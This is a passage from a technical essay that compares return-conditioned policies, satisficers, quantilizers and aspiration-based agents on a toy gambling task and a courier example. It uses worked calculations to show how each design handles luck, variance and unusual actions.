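With a standard of 0, only the safe action can have a positive score, so the agent settles on it. With a standard of 2, every score is negative, and actions the agent has tried less often have scores closer to zero, so it keeps returning to the gambles. In the long run, it tries each action in inverse proportion to that action's shortfall, which is 1 point for the safe action, 4.5 for the small gamble and 7 for the big one. By this calculation, the agent gambles 27% of the time and averages −0.20, about as bad as the return-conditioned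 policy with the command 1.

A standard of 5 makes the satisficer gamble 48% of the time and lowers its average to −1.21. That is still much better than the return-conditioned policy given the command 5, which takes the big gamble every time. This satisficer tries every action when its standard is too high, while the policy responds to an excessive command by concentrating on whichever action once produced a high return by luck.

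### How strict a quantilizer has to be

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines a quantilizer exactly, following Taylor's 2016 paper. Let D(a) be the base probability of action *a*. The agent ranks the actions from highest to lowest utility and goes down the list until their base probabilities add up to at least *q*. It then picks each action above the cut-off with probability D(a)/*q*. The action at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, and the actions below it get none. When outcomes are random, the ranking uses expected utility, which in this task is the expected return.

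A quantilizer with *q* = 1/3 always picks the safe action, because that action makes up a third of the random player's choices and fills the top third. With a larger *q*, it sometimes takes the small gamble.

At *q* = 1/2, the quantilizer takes the safe action with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 and the small gamble with probability 1/3. The return-conditioned policy has the same probabilities when given the command 1, but this match depends on the payoffs. If the small gamble lost 600 instead of 6, its average would fall below the big gamble's. The quantilizer would then move the remaining 1/3 to the big gamble and average −1, while the return-conditioned policy would keep it on the small gamble and average about −99.

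A quantilizer's choices also depend on its base distribution. In the data from people who mostly gambled, the safe action made up only 10% of choices. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/3 would play safe 30% of the time, take the small gamble 70% of the time and average −1.45. The return-conditioned policy does about the same on these data. The quantilizer avoids gambling entirely only if *q* is no larger than the safe action's share, which is 0.1 here.

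MIRI acknowledges this dependence and reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A satisficer that requires a set average doesn't have this problem, because whether an action passes doesn't depend on how often people chose it. But the operator has to know what a reasonable average is.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that satisficers and quantilizers would lose too much performance to be worth using, because they limit planning everywhere. The gambling task doesn't show this loss, since its safest action is also its best. But if an agent had a hundred equally common actions, of which one averaged 10 and the rest averaged 1, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would choose the best action only a tenth of the time and average 1.9. The objection is fair in tasks where excellent actions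 are rare.

### Ranking episodes instead of actions

A developer may have recorded episodes but no reliable estimate of each action's average reward. For this case, Carey describes a version in which the agent ranks demonstrations by the reward they received and imitates those in the top share *q*. Chen and colleagues used the same method when they trained an imitator on the best tenth of their data. In a stochastic environment, this method again leads the agent to imitate lucky episodes.

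The top third of 600 typical episodes of the gambling task is 200 episodes. A hundred of these are wins on the big gamble. The other hundred come from the 300 episodes that returned 1, and a third of those 300 are wins on the small gamble. The imitator therefore plays the big gamble half the time and the small one a sixth of the time. The table compares the two ways of ranking, assuming that tied episodes or actions are sampled evenly.

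| *q* | Average return, ranking actions by expected return | Average return, ranking episodes by recorded return |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1 | −5 |
| 1/3 | 1 | −2.58 |
| 1/2 | −0.17 | −1.78 |
| 2/3 | −0.75 | −1.38 |
| 1 | −2.17 | −2.17 |

A quantilizer that ranks actions by expected return never does worse with a smaller *q*. If it ranks episodes instead, lowering *q* helps at first but then greatly reduces its expected return, because the very best episodes all came from the worst action. At *q* = 1/3, ranking actions gives the optimal policy, while ranking episodes does worse than the random player it imitates.

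The exponential version that worries Marks is just as sensitive to whether the weights use actual or expected returns. If each recorded episode has a weight of exp(return), the policy takes the big gamble 95% of the time. If the weight uses the expected return instead, as in Zhou and Levine's formula, the policy nearly always takes the safe option.

Carey tested quantilizers on versions of a car-driving task, a hopping robot and a pinball game in which the reward given to the agent differed from what the designer wanted. In all three, the quantilizers did better by the designer's measure than agents that maximized the given reward. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

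These experiments provide evidence about flawed rewards but little about luck. The pinball data had 380 games, so the top 1% is about four games, and the method does not distinguish skilful games from lucky ones.

To avoid bad gambles, an agent therefore needs an accurate estimate of each action's average return and a standard strict enough to exclude those gambles. Commanding a moderate return provides neither, and it excludes a gamble only if the gamble's winnings happen to differ from the commanded return.

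### A limit on unusual actions

A quantilizer also gives some protection when its utilities are wrong. Carey proves that a quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base distribution does. If people take a dangerous action once in a thousand choices, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 takes it at most once in a hundred, however high the utility it assigns to the action. A satisficer has no such limit, because it may choose any action that meets its standard.

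For a single choice, a return-conditioned policy has the same kind of limit as a quantilizer, with *q* replaced by the share of records that reached the command. This is a good argument for a moderate command that many records reached, and the limit holds however much luck the records contain. But it only keeps rare actions fairly rare, so it doesn't help when the data policy gambled often.

In longer tasks the limit can fail badly. Suppose the courier is on time on 900 of 1,000 recorded mornings and always delivers 30 parcels on those days. On the other 100 mornings the courier is late and normally delivers 25, but once delivered 30 by driving along a footpath. A policy given the command 30 takes the footpath on every late morning, because no other route led to 30 after a late start. It therefore takes the footpath 100 times as often as the courier did, even though the courier delivered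 30 parcels on 90.1% of the recorded mornings.

The footpath does save the delivery, so the policy doesn't depend on luck here. The danger is that people nearly always avoid the footpath, presumably for reasons the parcel count leaves out. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.9 would use it on only about 1.1% of late mornings if it made a new choice each time.

A quantilizer's limit also weakens over many steps. If an agent makes ten separate choices with *q* = 0.5, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely as under the base distribution. This may partly explain Taylor's finding, reported by MIRI, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Quantilizing once over complete plans would keep the limit at a factor of 2, but a long task has far too many plans to rank.

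### A steady and a volatile action with the same average

If the big gamble's prize is raised from 5 to 17, its average return becomes 1, the same as the safe action's. A satisficer that requires an expected return of 1 now accepts both actions. If it picks between them at random, it loses 15 points in a quarter of its episodes.

A quantilizer's choice depends on how it breaks ties. Carey's definition, like Taylor's, lets the designer order tied actions arbitrarily, so with *q* = 1/3 the agent might take the big gamble every time or never. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) instead divides the probability between tied actions according to how common they are in the base distribution. With the random player's data, the agent would then play safe half the time and take the big gamble the other half. Neither rule depends on the size of the swings.

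ESPER has the same limit, because it also compares averages. The return-conditioned policy with the command 1 would avoid this version of the big gamble, but only because the gamble's possible returns are 17 and −15, and neither equals 1. The policy would still play the small gamble, which is worse on average.

An operator can weight losses more heavily in the utility function. If every lost point counts double, the big gamble's expected utility is (17 − 30)/2 = −6.5, and both the satisficer and the strict quantilizer reject it. This caution comes from the utility function rather than from either decision rule.

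### Agents that aim for a set average

Aspiration-based agents take a commanded return more literally. SatisfIA, a research project at the PIK institute in Potsdam, develops agents that pursue goals stated as constraints, called aspirations, instead of maximizing anything. In the simplest version, the agent tries to make its expected total equal a number the operator sets.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe the Decision Transformer as also aiming to achieve a requested return on average. An operator would like it to do that, but in a stochastic environment it often doesn't. With the command 1 in the gambling task, it averages −0.17, whereas an aspiration-based agent would always play safe, since no other mixture of actions averages 1. If the operator asked for an average of 5, the aspiration-based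 agent would calculate before its first move that the highest possible average is 1.

For a single quantity, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. It uses a model of the environment to calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that are possible from each state and after each action.
2. It picks a candidate action. If that action would make the average too high or too low, it picks a second one that errs in the other direction and randomizes between them in the right proportion.
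3. Once the next state is known, it moves the target to a matching position within the range of averages still possible from there.

The last step differs from how a Decision Transformer subtracts rewards from its command. In the two-round game, where a command of 2 led to erratic play, the safe action averages 0.9 and the gamble 0.5. The average total over both rounds can therefore be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.8. Suppose the operator asks for 1.5 and the agent starts with the safe action. The average total is then between 1.4 and 1.8, and 1.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. The range for the second round alone is 0.5 to 0.9, so the new target is 0.6, a quarter of the way up.

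To average 0.6, the agent gambles 75% of the time in the second round, regardless of the first round's outcome. Unlike the return-conditioned policy, it doesn't try to win back a loss.

An agent that aims for an average of exactly 1.5 doesn't gamble less than the return-conditioned policy. Each gamble lowers the expected total by 0.4, and gambling is the only way to lower it in this game, so every policy that averages 1.5 must gamble an average of 0.75 times per episode. The return-conditioned policy, which averages 1.52, gambles about 0.7 times.

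Heitzig (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 3. Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals*, applies the obvious remedy of extending the goal from a single average to a range. With a range from 1.5 up to the maximum of 1.8, the agent may play safe twice. Dima and colleagues note that an agent with this kind of range starts out as a satisficer. Their algorithm can narrow the range during the episode, so the agent may later avoid the maximum where a satisficer would accept it.

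An exact average makes more sense for quantities that can be too high or too low, such as room temperature. Dima and colleagues also allow several quantities at once. One example is an order for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each.

### Choosing the steadier way to reach an average

Many different policies can have the same average, which leaves room for further criteria. Suppose an operator of the gambling task asks for an average of exactly 0. The agent can get there with either gamble:

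| Mixture | Average return | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action 5/7, small gamble 2/7 | 0 | 6 |
| Safe action 5/6, big gamble 1/6 | 0 | 21.7 |

The second mixture gambles less often, but its returns vary much more. An agent that only had to reach the average could use either, while one that also preferred low variance would use the first.

Dima and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce variance. The simpler one is to prefer actions whose expected totals are close to the target. This picks the right mixture here, because the small gamble's average of −2.5 is closer to the target of 0 than the big gamble's −5. But it compares only averages, so it can favor an action with high variance. An action that returned 20 or −20 with equal probability would match the target exactly on average, even though its variance is 400.

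The more careful method calculates the variance of the total itself. The algorithm works backwards through the task, tracking both the average of the remaining total and the average of its square, and subtracts the square of the average at the end. The calculation depends on how the agent will act later, so it requires more computation. This method would reject the action with the 400-point variance. It would also distinguish the safe action from the big gamble with a prize of 17, which have the same average but variances of 0 and 256. It directly addresses indifference to variance, which the satisficer and the quantilizer leave to the utility function.

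Dima and colleagues also propose criteria for safety more generally. One favours actions similar to those of a default policy, perhaps learned from people, which restores some of the protection a quantilizer gets from its base distribution. Another discourages moving into states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable.

They advise against maximizing or minimizing any of these safety criteria outright, since they want to avoid extreme optimization. Instead, the agent gives each action a combined penalty and picks at random, favoring actions with lower penalties. They add that random choice may itself improve safety, because a random action is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". That is plausible if harmful actions are rare, but two of the three actions in the gambling task are bad gambles.

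An operator can also limit the probability of a particular event. In one version of the courier example, the crossing wrecks the van on one morning in 100 but has the same average as the ring road, 30. If the operator asks for an average of 30 and at most one wreck per thousand mornings, the agent can use the crossing on no more than a tenth of mornings. Giving a return-conditioned policy a second command for zero damage doesn't set this limit, because any crossing that happens not to wreck the van also meets the command.

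These guarantees depend on the assumption by Dima and colleagues that the agent's model has the correct probabilities, which is partly why their agents avoid counting on luck. The researchers suggest that an agent could learn the necessary averages instead, and say that preliminary experiments with a single quantity were encouraging.

Learning the averages may be harder for this kind of agent than for a maximizer, which only has to rank the actions correctly. Suppose a few lucky wins lead an agent to estimate the small gamble's average at −1 instead of −2.5. A maximizer would still choose the safe action. An agent that mixed the two actions to aim for an average of 0 would play each half the time, and its true average would be −0.75.
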